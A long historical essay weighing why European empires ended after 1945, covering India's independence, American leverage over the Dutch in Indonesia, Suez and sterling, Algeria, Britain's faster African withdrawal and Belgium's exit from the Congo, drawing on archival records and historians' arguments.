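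Hyam reports that by the end of 1945 Wavell and Auchinleck were warning of a possible organized rising that would paralyse the administration. Attlee thought the outcome would depend on the Indian Army, since an insurrection would be manageable if the army did its duty. Wavell concluded that Britain would have to go if the army and police failed it. He also wrote that Britain no longer had the resources to carry on, nor, he thought, the prestige or self-confidence. The first of these shortages is material and the other two are matters of belief, and Wavell did not say which mattered most.

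Other evidence suggests that Labour left India because it had promised to. Time reported in 1945 that the party had made Indian self-government an election promise. Whittington (2015), in *An Imperialist at Bay*, finds that Attlee and Cripps had supported reform in the wartime coalition while Churchill and his allies resisted it. In March 1947 Cripps told the Commons that Britain could stay only by rebuilding the services, sending many more troops and committing itself for 15 to 20 years. He rejected this as "both undesirable and impracticable", saying that it would break Britain's word and that the British public would not accept it.

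But the promise of self-government does not explain the date of British withdrawal. *Myths of continuity and European exceptionalism* traces British promises back to 1917, when the government declared responsible government its goal for India, and 1929, when the viceroy promised dominion status without saying when. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, called that promise "political trickery". In June 1946 the Labour cabinet was still refusing to name a date. The Conservatives did not openly propose to stay either. Their spokesman, John Anderson, moved an amendment that supported self-government "as soon as possible". He objected mainly to the fixed date, though the amendment also accused the government of ignoring its obligations to minorities and of offering no security or compensation to members of the Indian services. A Conservative government might have stayed longer,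 but it would have had the same shortage of troops and officials.

The remaining explanation for the end of British rule is Congress's popular support. Gandhi had led mass campaigns since 1920. During the boycott of foreign cloth, British cloth sales to India fell from 1,248 million yards in 1929 to 376 million two years later, although *Myths of continuity and European exceptionalism* also attributes the fall to the depression and Japanese competition. After the elections of 1945–46, Congress governed most of the provinces. Mohammad Shah, in *Cabinet Mission*, writes that Wavell tried to bring Congress into the central government in the summer of 1946 because he feared "mass action". Evidence from the districts is a better guide to the depth of this support than papers in London.

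However, Congress already had a mass following in 1942, and the government defeated it. By 1946 there were fewer British troops, the Indian ones seemed less dependable, and Britain had promised to leave. That promise had weakened British control because, as Cripps explained, Indian officials who expected a long career "naturally" began to look to the parties that would soon hold power. Japan's advance helped produce the 1942 offer, which changed what officials expected and so made it harder to govern against Congress. If that is right, military weakness, promises, Congress's strength and the loss of collaborators were all parts of one process, and a historian who credits only one of them has to explain how it would have worked without the others.

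### Attlee's remark about Gandhi

A popular account of independence gives most of the credit to Bose and very little to Gandhi. It relies heavily on a conversation that Attlee is supposed to have had with P. B. Chakraborty, a Calcutta judge who was acting governor of West Bengal at the time. Rajiv Shah (2016) dates the conversation to about 1956. Chakraborty asked why the British had left in such a hurry when the Quit India movement had died out long before 1947. Attlee gave several reasons, chiefly Bose's activities and their effect on the Indian forces. He slowly answered "minimal" when Chakraborty then asked how much Gandhi had influenced the decision.

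Chakraborty is the only source for the story, which he told in a letter to the publisher of a history of Bengal by R. C. Majumdar. *blast into past indian independence (2014)*, a blog post whose text comes from a 2006 newspaper, dates the letter to 30 March 1976, some twenty years after the conversation and nine years after Attlee's death. The Pioneer's *Netaji, not Congress, finally won freedom*, a column that relies on the story, says that Ranjan Borra first published it in 1982. Borra's article appeared in the journal of the Institute for Historical Review, an organization best known for Holocaust denial. Some retellings instead cite a 1967 book by Majumdar. If the story is in that book, it was published about eleven years after the conversation, but it would still be second-hand.

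The wording also varies. In some versions, Chakraborty asks about Gandhi's influence in general. In the version that the retired general G. D. Bakshi uses, Chakraborty asks about the Quit India movement, and Attlee's "several reasons" are reduced to the INA and the mutinies it had set off. *Did Clement Atlee say Mahatma Gandhi had 'minimal' role in Independence (2022)* traces Bakshi's version back to Borra.

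Attlee may well have said something like this. His letter to Bevin confirms that he worried about the army's loyalty. But he also told Bevin that nearly all the educated classes had become nationalists to some degree, and that a few hundred British officials could not govern against the active opposition of everyone in India who cared about politics. Gandhi had spent decades building that opposition. Attlee wrote the letter while he was making the decision, so it is much better evidence of his reasons than a judge's memory of one word.

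### Reasons written for an audience

Even contemporary papers need careful reading, because people choose their reasons to suit the reader. On 19 February 1947 the Foreign Office sent Washington a secret telegram, reproduced in the online archive CVCE, that presented the coming withdrawal as part of a long British policy of self-government for India. Attlee began his statement to the Commons the next day in the same way, as Hansard (1947) records. He cited the civil administration and armed forces' existing reliance largely on Indians as a sign of how much responsibility Britain had handed over. Seven weeks earlier he had given Bevin the same fact as a reason why Britain could not stay.

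Something similar happened after the naval mutiny. Gallman, the American chargé d'affaires in London, reported on 28 February 1946 what British officials had told his embassy about the unrest. Arthur Henderson, a junior minister, blamed Indian Communists with links to Moscow, then admitted that he had no proof of Soviet influence. He may have believed the Communists were responsible, but this explanation was also likely to interest Americans at that moment and was less embarrassing than blaming racial insults and bad food.

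Attlee's private letter is not necessarily better evidence of his motives than the public speech. He was trying to persuade Bevin, who wanted to hold on and would have been more impressed by a shortage of troops than by an appeal to principle. Attlee might have written much the same letter even if he had left India purely from conviction. He also made one argument that was not about capacity, writing that governing by force would mean shootings, which very few people in Britain would support.

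Cabinet papers are better evidence of when ministers made decisions than of why. They establish that ministers refused a deadline in June 1946 and accepted one by February 1947, so any explanation of the timing has to include something that changed in between. They also record which options ministers discussed, but are less helpful about options that nobody proposed. Cripps described the plan to stay for 15 to 20 years only in order to reject it, and the papers do not show whether it was unaffordable or had become unthinkable.

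The published papers are also British. Mansergh and Moon say the final volume of their *Constitutional Relations Between Britain and India* draws chiefly on the records of the India Office, the cabinet and its India committee, along with Mountbatten's archive. Sailors and strikers appear in such files mostly as officials saw them. In *Rethinking Decolonization*, Thomas and Thompson (2018) warn historians against starting from the known end of empire and collecting the causes that seem to lead there. Anyone who reads the Indian papers knowing what happened in 1947 will find many warnings of collapse, and can easily forget that the cabinet rejected Wavell's.

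### Weakened empires that fought on

Exhaustion was not enough to end an empire, since the European powers tried to return to Asia in 1945. British and Indian troops landed in Java and southern Vietnam to disarm the Japanese, and held ground that the Dutch and French then took over. In 1946 Britain took more direct control of Malaya than it had before the war, and from 1948 it fought a long campaign against Communist guerrillas there. France and the Netherlands had both been occupied by Germany and were in no better condition than Britain. France still went to war in Vietnam in 1946 and put down a rising in Madagascar in 1947.

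Poverty could even give an imperial power a reason to fight for a colony. The Dutch offensive of July 1947 aimed at the plantations and oilfields of Java and Sumatra, whose exports could earn dollars. Malaya's rubber and tin gave Britain a similar reason to stay there while it was leaving India.

A defender of the exhaustion argument can reply that a country's strength should be measured against the size of the task. The Dutch sent more than 100,000 soldiers to Indonesia, which had about 70 million people, or roughly one soldier for every 700 inhabitants. India had about 400 million people, so the same ratio would have required more than 570,000 British troops, over a third of everyone still in Britain's armed forces at the end of 1946. Malaya had only about five million people, and Britain could find enough soldiers. This argument explains the contrast between India and Malaya fairly well.

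The material explanation works less well for the Dutch, who had fewer resources than Britain but spent four years on a task that was too big for them. They could continue partly because American aid was supporting their economy at home, until Washington threatened to withdraw it.

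## Government records on American and Soviet pressure

The Marshall Plan gave the United States leverage over the Dutch, but Washington made little use of it until late 1948. American policymakers had Cold War reasons both to end colonial rule and to prolong it, and historians credit the Cold War with both hastening and delaying the end of empire. A colonial war could discredit moderate nationalists and leave communists as the only people still fighting colonial rule. That was a reason to push the Europeans out early, while a friendly government could still take over. But the colonial powers were also America's allies in Europe. Humiliating them, or letting communists take a colony from them, might help the Soviet Union more than a few extra years of colonial rule would, so it could make sense for Washington to pay for those years.

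Both policies came from the same fear. Which one the Cold War produced in a given colony depended on who was likely to take power there and how badly the United States needed the country that ruled it.

The Soviet Union had less leverage than the United States over Britain, France and the Netherlands because it gave them no aid to withdraw. It could recognize and arm their opponents and denounce the three governments at the United Nations. But in American and British files it appears mostly as the power that would gain if something went wrong. Those files are good evidence of what Western officials feared, but not of what Moscow intended.

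### Indonesia, 1948–49

On 18 September 1948 communists seized the city of Madiun in East Java with the help of a unit of the Indonesian Republic's army. In *The Consul General at Batavia (Livengood) to the Secretary of State*, Livengood (1948) passed on the Republic's promise to restore its authority by every means it had. Officials in its capital, Yogyakarta, seemed almost relieved that the fight had come into the open, according to a telegram in the files of the US State Department (1948). In *Critchley to Department of External Affairs*, Tom Critchley, the Australian on the United Nations committee mediating in Indonesia, estimated the rebels' strength at about four battalions. He reported that the main fear was that the Dutch would attack in the name of anticommunism and swing popular support behind the rising. The Dutch held off, and the Republic crushed the rising within weeks.

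After Madiun, the Dutch could no longer plausibly tell the Americans that Dutch forces were holding back communism in Java. *Communism in Indonesia*, a 1948 assessment, predicted that another Dutch offensive would bring down the moderate Republican government and expose the whole nationalist movement to a communist takeover. George Kennan, who ran the State Department's planning staff, told his superiors in December that the choice was between the Republic and chaos, which would let the communists in.

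The Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), which ran the Marshall Plan, had by then authorized $61.8 million for the Dutch East Indies. The Australian cable *Embassy in Washington to Department of External Affairs* (1948) reported that the ECA had been approving more than $5 million a week, but cut this to $200,000 in the week ending 1 December and then to nothing. On 10 December the ECA allotted the Netherlands $74 million for shipments in 1949. Lovett (1948) explained in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Consulate General at Batavia* that the ECA had kept the right to review any part meant for Indonesia. The State Department also told the Dutch that a new offensive would lead to a long guerrilla war and drain their finances. The Australians, in another cable from their Washington embassy, took this as a veiled threat to American loans and aid.

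The Dutch attacked anyway on 19 December, taking Yogyakarta and capturing most of the Republic's leaders. Three days later Washington halted Marshall aid to the Indies but not to the Netherlands, as NZPA's *Marshall Aid Halted* reported at the time.

A more serious threat came on 31 March 1949, when the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, called on the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson. Both were about to sign the North Atlantic Treaty. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1949) is Acheson's record of the meeting. He told Stikker that Americans believed "the Dutch were wrong", and that this belief gravely endangered further Marshall aid to the Netherlands. It was also why a proposal in Congress, the Brewster Amendment, was gaining support despite the administration's opposition. Without a settlement in Indonesia, Acheson added, there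 was no chance that Congress would pay for Dutch military supplies. Stikker warned that his government might then reconsider signing the treaty. Acheson did not give way, and the Dutch signed four days later.

Van der Eng (1988), in *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49*, uses Dutch records to dispute the usual account, repeated by USINDO (2011), that the threat to Marshall aid made the Dutch accept Indonesian independence. Neither the offer of aid in June 1947 nor the apparent threat to it in December 1948 stopped the Dutch from launching their two offensives, which they called "police actions".

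This is a strong objection to the idea that the Dutch did whatever their American funders wanted. It is weaker for the following months, because Acheson was now talking about the Netherlands' own aid and future arms. On 7 May 1949 the Dutch agreed to let the Republic's leaders return to Yogyakarta, and in December they transferred sovereignty. But Stikker had told Acheson in March that his government was prepared to restore those leaders on certain conditions, and the guerrilla war that the State Department had predicted was also under way. American pressure probably hastened and enlarged a concession that the Dutch had begun to make, but the documents do not show how much of it was due to the guerrillas.

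### Paying for the French war in Indochina

In Vietnam, by contrast, the United States backed France against the Viet Minh, who were led by the communist Ho Chi Minh. In January 1950 China and the Soviet Union recognized Ho's government. In February the United States recognized a rival Vietnamese state under the former emperor Bao Dai, to which France had granted limited self-government. President Truman approved the first $10 million of military aid that May. By fiscal year 1954 annual aid had reached about $1.1 billion, or 78 per cent of the cost of the war. These figures come from the Pentagon Papers, the secret Defense Department history that Daniel Ellsberg leaked in 1971.

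American officials urged France to give Vietnam real independence, partly because they thought Bao Dai would never attract nationalists without it. But paying for the war gave them little control over it. French ministers could answer that they had no reason to fight for a country they were about to leave, and the Americans did not want to take over the fighting. The Americans also needed French votes for the European Defence Community, a plan to rearm West Germany within a European army. Stikker had made a similar counter-threat in 1949, but he had much less to bargain with.

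American money almost certainly prolonged French rule in Indochina. Without it, France would probably have had to negotiate a year or two earlier, though Chinese weapons and training were also making the Viet Minh harder to beat. The aid also complicates the argument that France left because of the expense. By 1954, France could get money from others more easily than anything else, but it could not replace the garrison it lost at Dien Bien Phu.

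The nationalists' politics probably help explain why Washington backed them in Indonesia, where they fought communists, and opposed them in Indochina, where they were communists. But France also mattered more than the Netherlands to the defence of Europe, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the nationalists' politics.

### Suez

Egypt was not a colony in 1956. Britain had recognized its independence in 1922, though it kept troops there until June 1956. On 26 July Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal. Israel invaded on 29 October under a plan it had made with Britain and France, which began their own attack two days later.

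Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, explains why Britain was so exposed. The Bank of England kept the pound at $2.80 by buying pounds with its dollars whenever others were selling. It tried to hold at least $2 billion in reserve because it expected traders to treat anything less as a sign that Britain might devalue. That fear would give them a reason to sell pounds at once, which would use up more dollars. Britain could borrow from the United States or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but a large IMF loan would also need American support.

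Macmillan, still Chancellor of the Exchequer, had come home from Washington in September confident that the Americans would help, but they did not. On 6 November the cabinet agreed to a ceasefire, and Macmillan then found that Washington also wanted British troops out of Egypt. On 22 November he sent a telegram to the US Treasury Secretary, George Humphrey, which The National Archives' *Suez and the United States* reproduces. He wrote that it would be "a major victory for the communists" if the dispute ended in economic disaster for the free world. Humphrey replied that America would help when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations".

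On 3 December the cabinet set 22 December as the deadline for withdrawal, a day before Macmillan had to announce that the reserves had fallen below $2 billion. Humphrey promptly proposed that Britain draw $561 million from the IMF, with another $739 million available on request. Time reported low whistles of dismay when Macmillan told the Commons that the reserves had dropped by $279 million in November.

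The withdrawal is an unusually clear case of financial leverage, since Washington set a condition and backed a large IMF loan the same day Britain met it. The role of financial pressure in the ceasefire four weeks earlier is less clear. The Spectator (1990) reports that Macmillan told the cabinet that the first week's losses were about three times the true figure of $85 million. He also blamed heavy selling in New York, including by the Federal Reserve Bank there, but the American government's holdings of pounds fell by only £4 million between the end of September and the end of December. Whether he was mistaken or wanted to frighten his colleagues, ministers were responding partly to a loss that had not yet happened. They also faced hostile votes at the United Nations and a Soviet letter that hinted at rocket attacks, though most historians think the pound worried them more.

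Beliefs mattered in the currency market too. Britain earned more abroad than it spent in 1956, so it was not short of dollars as it had been in 1947. Klug and Smith's *Suez and Sterling, 1956* uses daily exchange rates to show that traders had lost confidence in the $2.80 rate as early as July, before any invasion. American support was so valuable because it could restore that confidence, which was already weak enough to make an American refusal dangerous.

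### Did Suez speed up African independence?

A common view is that Suez exposed Britain's weakness, encouraged nationalists everywhere and showed ministers that they could no longer hold colonies by force. The crisis also ended Anthony Eden's time as prime minister.

The dates give this view only modest support. Britain had agreed at a conference in early 1956 to aim for Malayan independence by August 1957, and in September 1956, before the invasion, it set the date for the Gold Coast. For most of the rest of Africa, British policy did not speed up until after the election of October 1959. If the shock of 1956 caused that change three years later, it must have done so through some intermediate cause.

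Peden (2012), in *Suez and Britain's Decline as a World Power*, compared the government's policy reviews from before and after the crisis. He concludes that Suez only confirmed what officials already knew, that Britain depended on the United States. The Foreign Office, the Commonwealth Relations Office and the Colonial Office were slow to accept a smaller role for Britain. He argues that they began to accept one from 1959 because the Treasury had pressed the case that defence spending was harming the economy, and because Britain's population was growing slowly compared with those of America, the Soviet Union and the new European Economic Community. Peden also responds to the historian Gerold Krozewski, who thinks Suez mattered because it revealed how fragile the British economy was without American support. Peden points out that the Treasury knew the pound was weak before the crisis began.

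That reply is convincing about the Treasury but less so about everyone else. Nationalists in Nairobi and most members of Parliament had not read the Treasury's papers. Suez may have changed what they thought Britain could get away with, and policy reviews would be unlikely to show such a change.

More significantly, the United States did not threaten the pound again. In 1956 British troops were also fighting insurgents in Malaya and Cyprus, which, unlike Egypt, were colonies, but Washington did not do so over either. Hack notes that even after Suez the United States wanted Britain to manage its withdrawal from empire carefully and valued it as an ally in several regions. France, which had also been forced to withdraw from Suez, went on fighting in Algeria for more than five years. Suez shows that a creditor can stop a military operation when the debtor's currency is under attack and the creditor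 is willing to let it fall, but those conditions did not hold in Africa in 1960.

### From rule to influence

Louis and Robinson (1994) argued in *The Imperialism of Decolonization* that after 1945 the British Empire survived as part of an Anglo-American partnership, backed by American money and power. They saw decolonization largely as a change of method. As formal rule became a liability in the Cold War, the two countries replaced it with influence over friendly successor states through aid, trade, military agreements and sympathetic local leaders.

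Robinson and Jack Gallagher had already argued in 1953 that Victorian Britain preferred to extend its control "informally if possible and formally if necessary". If influence had always been the aim, Britain could end formal rule over a colony and still get what it wanted from it.

British Guiana fits the thesis well. The Kennedy administration feared that independence under the colony's elected leader, Cheddi Jagan, would produce a second Cuba, and pressed Britain to keep him from leading the country to independence. Britain changed the voting system to proportional representation. Jagan's party still won the most votes in December 1964, but a rival coalition took office and led the country to independence in 1966. American pressure delayed the end of colonial rule until a government more acceptable to Washington was in place.

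Some historians, including Max Beloff, object to the term "informal empire". In an essay that Times Higher Education's *The emperor of imperialism* describes, Beloff called it "a contradiction in terms" because he thought the core of empire was governing people rather than profiting from them. His objection is persuasive when the question is why colonial rule ended. Ghana after 1957 had its own army, foreign policy and vote at the United Nations, and its government quarrelled with Britain. If Ghana was still in an empire, then "empire" no longer means the colonial rule whose end we are trying to explain.

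Another difficulty is that the influence often failed to appear. Hack writes that British hopes of leading a grateful Commonwealth soon looked fanciful. India stayed out of the defence arrangements Britain wanted, and in 1967 British forces left Aden to what became a Marxist state with Soviet and Chinese support. These failures do not refute Louis and Robinson if their claim is about what London and Washington intended. The officials who answered Macmillan's request for a profit and loss account valued the goodwill of future governments for much the same reason. But the thesis is incomplete as an account of causes without an explanation of why influence had become cheaper than rule, and much of that explanation is that people were making rule expensive.

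American pressure was also weak across most of Africa, and Thomas (2008), in *Innocent Abroad?*, writes that there was no sustained effort to make the European powers leave. The State Department did not create a bureau for African affairs until 1958. American officials saw little economic value in the French colonies south of the Sahara, did not want to offend Paris, feared communist gains and tended to think Africans unready to govern themselves. Thomas adds that American consuls and businessmen in Africa had more influence than historians have assumed, and that they warned Washington that nationalists and trade unions were growing stronger. Their reports did not lead to anything like Acheson's warning to Stikker, and most of France's African colonies became independent in 1960 without one.

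Sometimes the Americans wanted the British to stay. Louis's address in the American Historical Association's *Wm. Roger Louis* describes the dismay of Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, when Britain decided in 1968 to withdraw its forces from Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Rusk was already dealing with the war in Vietnam and did not want to take over British commitments as well. Britain nevertheless withdrew by the end of 1971.

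### Competing for Asian and African opinion

The threats in these cases were material, but the reasons for them partly concerned other people's beliefs. On 1 November 1956 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the newly independent countries would turn to the Soviet Union if they saw the United States as tied to British and French colonialism. The Soviet Union was crushing a revolt in Hungary that same week, and Dulles was bitter that the invasion of Egypt had spoiled the contrast between Soviet and Western conduct.

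If Asians and Africans had been indifferent to colonial rule, Washington would still have had the dollars to put pressure on Britain's weak currency, but Dulles would have lost his main reason for doing so. This part of the pressure therefore depended on ideas. Dulles needed only to think that others held anticolonial beliefs and that their governments had votes, bases or raw materials worth competing for, whether or not he shared those beliefs. Anticolonial movements understood this, and the Algerian nationalists took their case to the United Nations partly to make France's war embarrassing for its allies.

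Acheson's conversation with Stikker shows that a norm against aggression also influenced politics inside the United States. When the Dutch ambassador suggested that any conditions on aid should be reasonable and apply to everyone, Acheson replied that the issue was one of "hard political facts" and not of principle. But the political pressure came from voters and members of Congress who thought the Dutch had committed aggression. Acheson may have exaggerated their anger to improve his bargaining position, though the Brewster Amendment did have real support.

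Thomas thinks that racism in the United States weakened American arguments for colonial reform in the competition for opinion. Newspapers in Dakar, for example, followed the slow progress of American desegregation. Thomas and Thompson argue more broadly that colonialism and the denial of rights concerned more people, and more tangibly, than the ideological divide between Washington and Moscow. They argue that struggles against empire spread the Cold War around the world and changed it, so treating superpower rivalry as an outside force that acted on the colonies gets part of the causation backwards. Fraser (2013), in *Decolonization and the Cold War*, likewise sees decolonization as a rethinking of race, citizenship and world order that the two blocs could never contain.

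The United States weighed Asian and African approval against its other aims. It paid for the French war in Indochina knowing that many Asians saw it as a colonial war. In December 1960, the General Assembly adopted its declaration against colonialism by 89 votes to none, with the United States among nine countries that abstained. The American delegation had wanted to vote in favour, but Eisenhower overruled it after a personal appeal from Macmillan.

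## Comparing Britain, France, Belgium and Portugal

Britain, France, Belgium and Portugal all abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted its declaration against colonialism in December 1960. By then Belgium had left the Congo and Britain was bringing forward independence in East Africa, but France was still fighting in Algeria and Portugal was about to begin thirteen years of war to keep its colonies. All four governments faced much the same criticism from abroad, so that criticism cannot explain why they behaved differently, though it may help to explain why they all left in the end.

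Domestic politics differed among the four countries. Spruyt (1997), in *The End of Empires*, recommends asking the same questions about each empire, because studying a single case cannot separate the possible causes. He also points out that if each country's domestic politics is needed to explain the end of its empire, it is harder to argue that empire in general had become obsolete. Several countries may have had their own reasons to leave at about the same time.

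### Who had a stake and who had a veto

Kahler (1984), in *Decolonization in Britain and France*, asked why French leaders resisted change so much more than British ones. He answers that the colonies also influenced the countries that ruled them, through political parties, firms, settlers and other colonial populations, and the state's own soldiers and officials. He argues that by the 1950s the colonies mattered too little to either economy for economic interests to settle the question, so the choice was political.

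Right-wing parties were especially vulnerable because they relied on nationalism to hold their supporters together. The British Conservatives had little competition for right-wing votes and their leaders controlled the party firmly, so members who hated the retreat from empire had no real alternative. In France, several parties competed for the same voters, and a politician who proposed concessions could lose them to one who refused. On the left, Labour united behind rapid decolonization, while the French Socialists split over a war that their own leader had escalated. Kahler finds that investors and traders who depended on the empire were hostile at first but came to acquiesce.

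Spruyt argues in *Ending Empire* that the more a country's institutions divide power, the more chances hard-liners have to veto concessions, and the more likely a violent conflict becomes. The veto may belong to a coalition partner, a faction of the ruling party, or an army that might disobey.

The two accounts agree about Britain and France, but Kahler is mainly concerned with who had a stake in the empire, and Spruyt with who could block a decision to leave it. Having a large stake doesn't guarantee a veto, and people who have a veto may not want to use it. Belgium and Portugal help to separate the two factors.

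### Algeria

France invaded Algeria in 1830 and from 1848 governed the north as part of France itself. By 1954 about a million of Algeria's roughly ten million people were European. A 1947 law gave Europeans and Muslims equal numbers of seats in an Algerian assembly, although Muslims outnumbered Europeans by about eight to one. Officials also rigged the Muslim elections. The Europeans also elected members of the French parliament, who could have considerable influence because the Fourth Republic, France's postwar regime, had about twenty governments in twelve years.

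The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt on 1 November 1954. French ministers replied that Algeria was France. Spruyt, drawing on the political scientist Ian Lustick, argues that because of this belief Paris could no more weigh the costs and benefits of keeping Algeria than those of keeping Burgundy. Ideas could therefore prolong an empire as well as end one. In March 1956 the Socialist prime minister, Guy Mollet, accepted independence for Morocco and Tunisia, which France had ruled as protectorates and never claimed as French soil. That month parliament also gave him special powers to fight in Algeria. The government, the parties and world opinion were the same in all three cases, but Algeria had a different legal status and a much larger settler population. France also had a military reason to leave Morocco and Tunisia, because it wanted to free troops there for the war in Algeria.

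Mollet had won office promising peace. When he visited Algiers in February 1956, a settler crowd pelted him with tomatoes, and he dropped his chosen governor, whom the settlers distrusted. As Kahler recounts, he then escalated the war. He sent conscripts, and French forces in Algeria grew to about 400,000.

The settlers went further two years later. In February 1958 French aircraft bombed Sakiet Sidi Youssef, a Tunisian village near an FLN base, and killed about seventy people. Britain and the United States offered to mediate, and in April the French parliament brought down the government for cooperating with them. On 13 May, as Pierre Pflimlin prepared to take office, a crowd of settlers in Algiers seized the government headquarters because they suspected him of wanting to negotiate. The army command under General Raoul Salan sided with the crowd, and paratroopers from Algeria took Corsica.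 Parliament gave way on 1 June and made Charles de Gaulle prime minister. That autumn French voters approved the constitution of a Fifth Republic with a much stronger president.

Kahler contrasts this with Nairobi in January 1953, when white settlers tried to storm Government House after Mau Mau insurgents killed a European family. The governor, Evelyn Baring, refused to see them and sent their own leaders out to calm them. The army took no part, and the incident hardly registered in British politics.

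De Gaulle did not move straight towards independence. By 1959 the army was doing better than at any time in the war. An electrified fence along the Tunisian border kept most of the FLN's trained soldiers and supplies out of Algeria. From February 1959 General Maurice Challe swept the mountains region by region, and the FLN's strength inside the country fell by about half, according to French estimates. The army also moved some two million villagers into camps. In June 1960 commanders from one FLN district secretly met de Gaulle in Paris to discuss a ceasefire.

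Yet in September 1959, with Challe's offensive under way, de Gaulle offered Algerians a choice that included independence. A year later he was speaking of an "Algerian Algeria", and in January 1961 about three-quarters of voters in metropolitan France approved self-determination. Four generals, including Challe and Salan, seized Algiers that April, but most conscripts would not follow them and the coup collapsed within days. Settlers and renegade officers formed the Secret Army Organization (OAS), which McDougall describes as armed groups set up to resist decolonization. France signed a ceasefire at Evian in March 1962, and Algeria became independent on 5 July.

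The change of republic is good evidence for Spruyt's rule because it altered the institutions while the war and the settlers stayed the same. The new constitution let de Gaulle appeal directly to voters, bypassing the parties, and the failed coup broke the army's power to block him. But having fewer vetoes only made it easier to leave Algeria and does not explain why he came to want to. The Fourth Republic had also left Indochina, Morocco and Tunisia despite having more vetoes.

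Connelly (2002), in *A Diplomatic Revolution*, argues that the FLN won through international recognition what it could not win on the battlefield. It lobbied at the United Nations and formed a provisional government in Cairo in September 1958, which China and the Arab states recognized. As Clancy-Smith (2012), in *The End of Empire and the Transnational System*, summarizes the argument, France's bargaining power fell as its military strength in Algeria grew. Its insistence that the war was an internal matter only drew in more outsiders. France lost bargaining power partly because the measures that worked against the guerrillas, such as torture and the camps, gave FLN diplomats their best material.

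Connelly rejects the familiar story that de Gaulle granted independence. He portrays de Gaulle as ambiguous and less far-sighted than admirers believed. In his account, de Gaulle wanted France to be independent of the United States, but the war hindered this by making him need American tolerance and other countries' votes.

This explains the timing better than the fighting does, and better than American money does, since France had needed a large loan from the United States and others in January 1958 but had much healthier finances by 1960. Still, it separates victory abroad from defeat in the field too sharply. The FLN had a case to argue at the United Nations only because the war continued, and the French army's gains depended on hundreds of thousands of soldiers staying indefinitely. In December 1960 large Muslim crowds in Algiers waved FLN flags, which suggests that the army had beaten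 the guerrillas without winning over the people. De Gaulle may have been responding to that failure and to French weariness with the war as much as to foreign opinion.

### Britain's change of pace, 1959–61

In January 1959 British ministers and the East African governors expected Tanganyika to become independent around 1970, and Kenya and Uganda around 1975. Tanganyika became independent in December 1961, Uganda in 1962 and Kenya in 1963.

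Two events of 3 March 1959 had embarrassed the government. At Hola, a detention camp in Kenya, guards beat eleven prisoners to death after they refused to work, and officials first blamed the deaths on drinking water. In Nyasaland, now Malawi, Africans were protesting against a federation dominated by white settlers from Southern Rhodesia. The governor declared an emergency and detained their leader, Hastings Banda, and more than a thousand others. Security forces killed about fifty people. A judge, Patrick Devlin, investigated for the government and reported in July that Nyasaland was, no doubt temporarily, "a police state". He also found no good evidence of the massacre plot that ministers had cited to justify the emergency.

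The Conservative Enoch Powell made one of the fiercest attacks in Parliament over Hola, insisting that Britain could not have lower standards in Africa than at home. Porter counts him among the few people in Britain who really minded losing the empire, so Powell's criticism was hardly a pretext for leaving it.

Voters seem to have minded less, since the Conservatives increased their majority in October 1959. If Hola and Nyasaland had an effect, it was on ministers, especially Iain Macleod, who became Colonial Secretary after the election. He later said that Hola had convinced him that Britain could no longer govern Africa by the old methods. In *The Spectator* in 1964, he agreed that he had deliberately hastened independence and said that any other policy would have led to "terrible bloodshed". He pointed out that Britain had failed to hold even Cyprus with a large force and that de Gaulle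 had failed to contain Algeria.

Macleod's reasons were both ideational (what a British government could decently do, after Hola) and material (what it was able to do, given Cyprus and Algeria). Hola alone is unlikely to have changed policy, because British forces had killed thousands of people in Kenya a few years earlier without a comparable change. Britain's capacity was also shrinking, since the government had decided in 1957 to abolish conscription. It called up the last men in 1960, when France was using conscripts to hold Algeria. A minister who expected several African revolts at once would have had few soldiers to send.

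Both theories fit what followed. Lord Salisbury, a former Conservative minister, denounced Macleod in 1961 as "too clever by half", and many Conservative MPs opposed his plans for Northern Rhodesia. But they had no rival party to join and no way to block the cabinet. Macmillan moved Macleod to another post that October, but the policy continued. Porter observes that the Conservatives, who had accused Labour of abandoning the empire too hastily, were just as hasty in office. He thinks this may show how hard the trend was to resist, though it could equally show how little domestic politics hindered it.

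Settlers were a greater obstacle where they controlled a local state. Kenya's roughly 60,000 Europeans elected no one to Westminster and did not command the army. In Southern Rhodesia, the white minority had governed itself since 1923 and had its own armed forces. It declared independence in 1965 to avoid majority rule, and Britain did not use force to stop it.

### Belgium leaves the Congo

In 1956 a Belgian academic, Jef Van Bilsen, caused an outcry by proposing that the Congo become independent in thirty years. It became independent in less than five. In January 1959 rioting broke out in the capital, Léopoldville, after the authorities banned a political meeting, and forty-nine people died by the official count. Within ten days the Belgian government promised independence but gave no date. A year later it invited Congolese leaders to a conference in Brussels, where the rival parties formed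 a common front and demanded independence almost at once. Belgium agreed to 30 June 1960.

Kahler's emphasis on stakes explains the Belgian case fairly well. The Congo had around 100,000 Europeans, but many were company employees, officials or missionaries, and they had no seats in the Belgian parliament. The companies had far more to lose, since they controlled the Congo's copper, but they expected to go on mining it after independence. Belgian officials expected to keep running the administration, and Belgian officers expected to keep commanding the army. Leaving quickly therefore seemed less damaging to Belgian interests than it turned out to be.

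Belgium is a more awkward case for Spruyt, because a coalition governed it and coalitions ought to give hard-liners more chances to obstruct. But a veto preserves whatever would happen without an agreement. In Algeria, a war that had already begun would continue. The Belgian constitution allowed the government to send only volunteers to defend a colony, and the Socialist opposition would not support a colonial war, so it was easier to block a war than a withdrawal.

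Money also played a part in Belgium's decision to leave the Congo, because the colony's budget had been in trouble since copper prices fell in 1957. But the fear of a war like the one in Algeria mattered more than the existing deficit. As with Macleod, the fear was of a material cost, and it rested on a belief about what the Congolese would do.

A fast withdrawal was not necessarily peaceful. Belgium left the Congo quickly, and the violence came after the handover. Five days after independence, the army mutinied against its Belgian officers, and most Belgian officials fled. Belgium sent troops back without the new government's consent, and the copper province of Katanga seceded with Belgian help.

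### Portugal's wars

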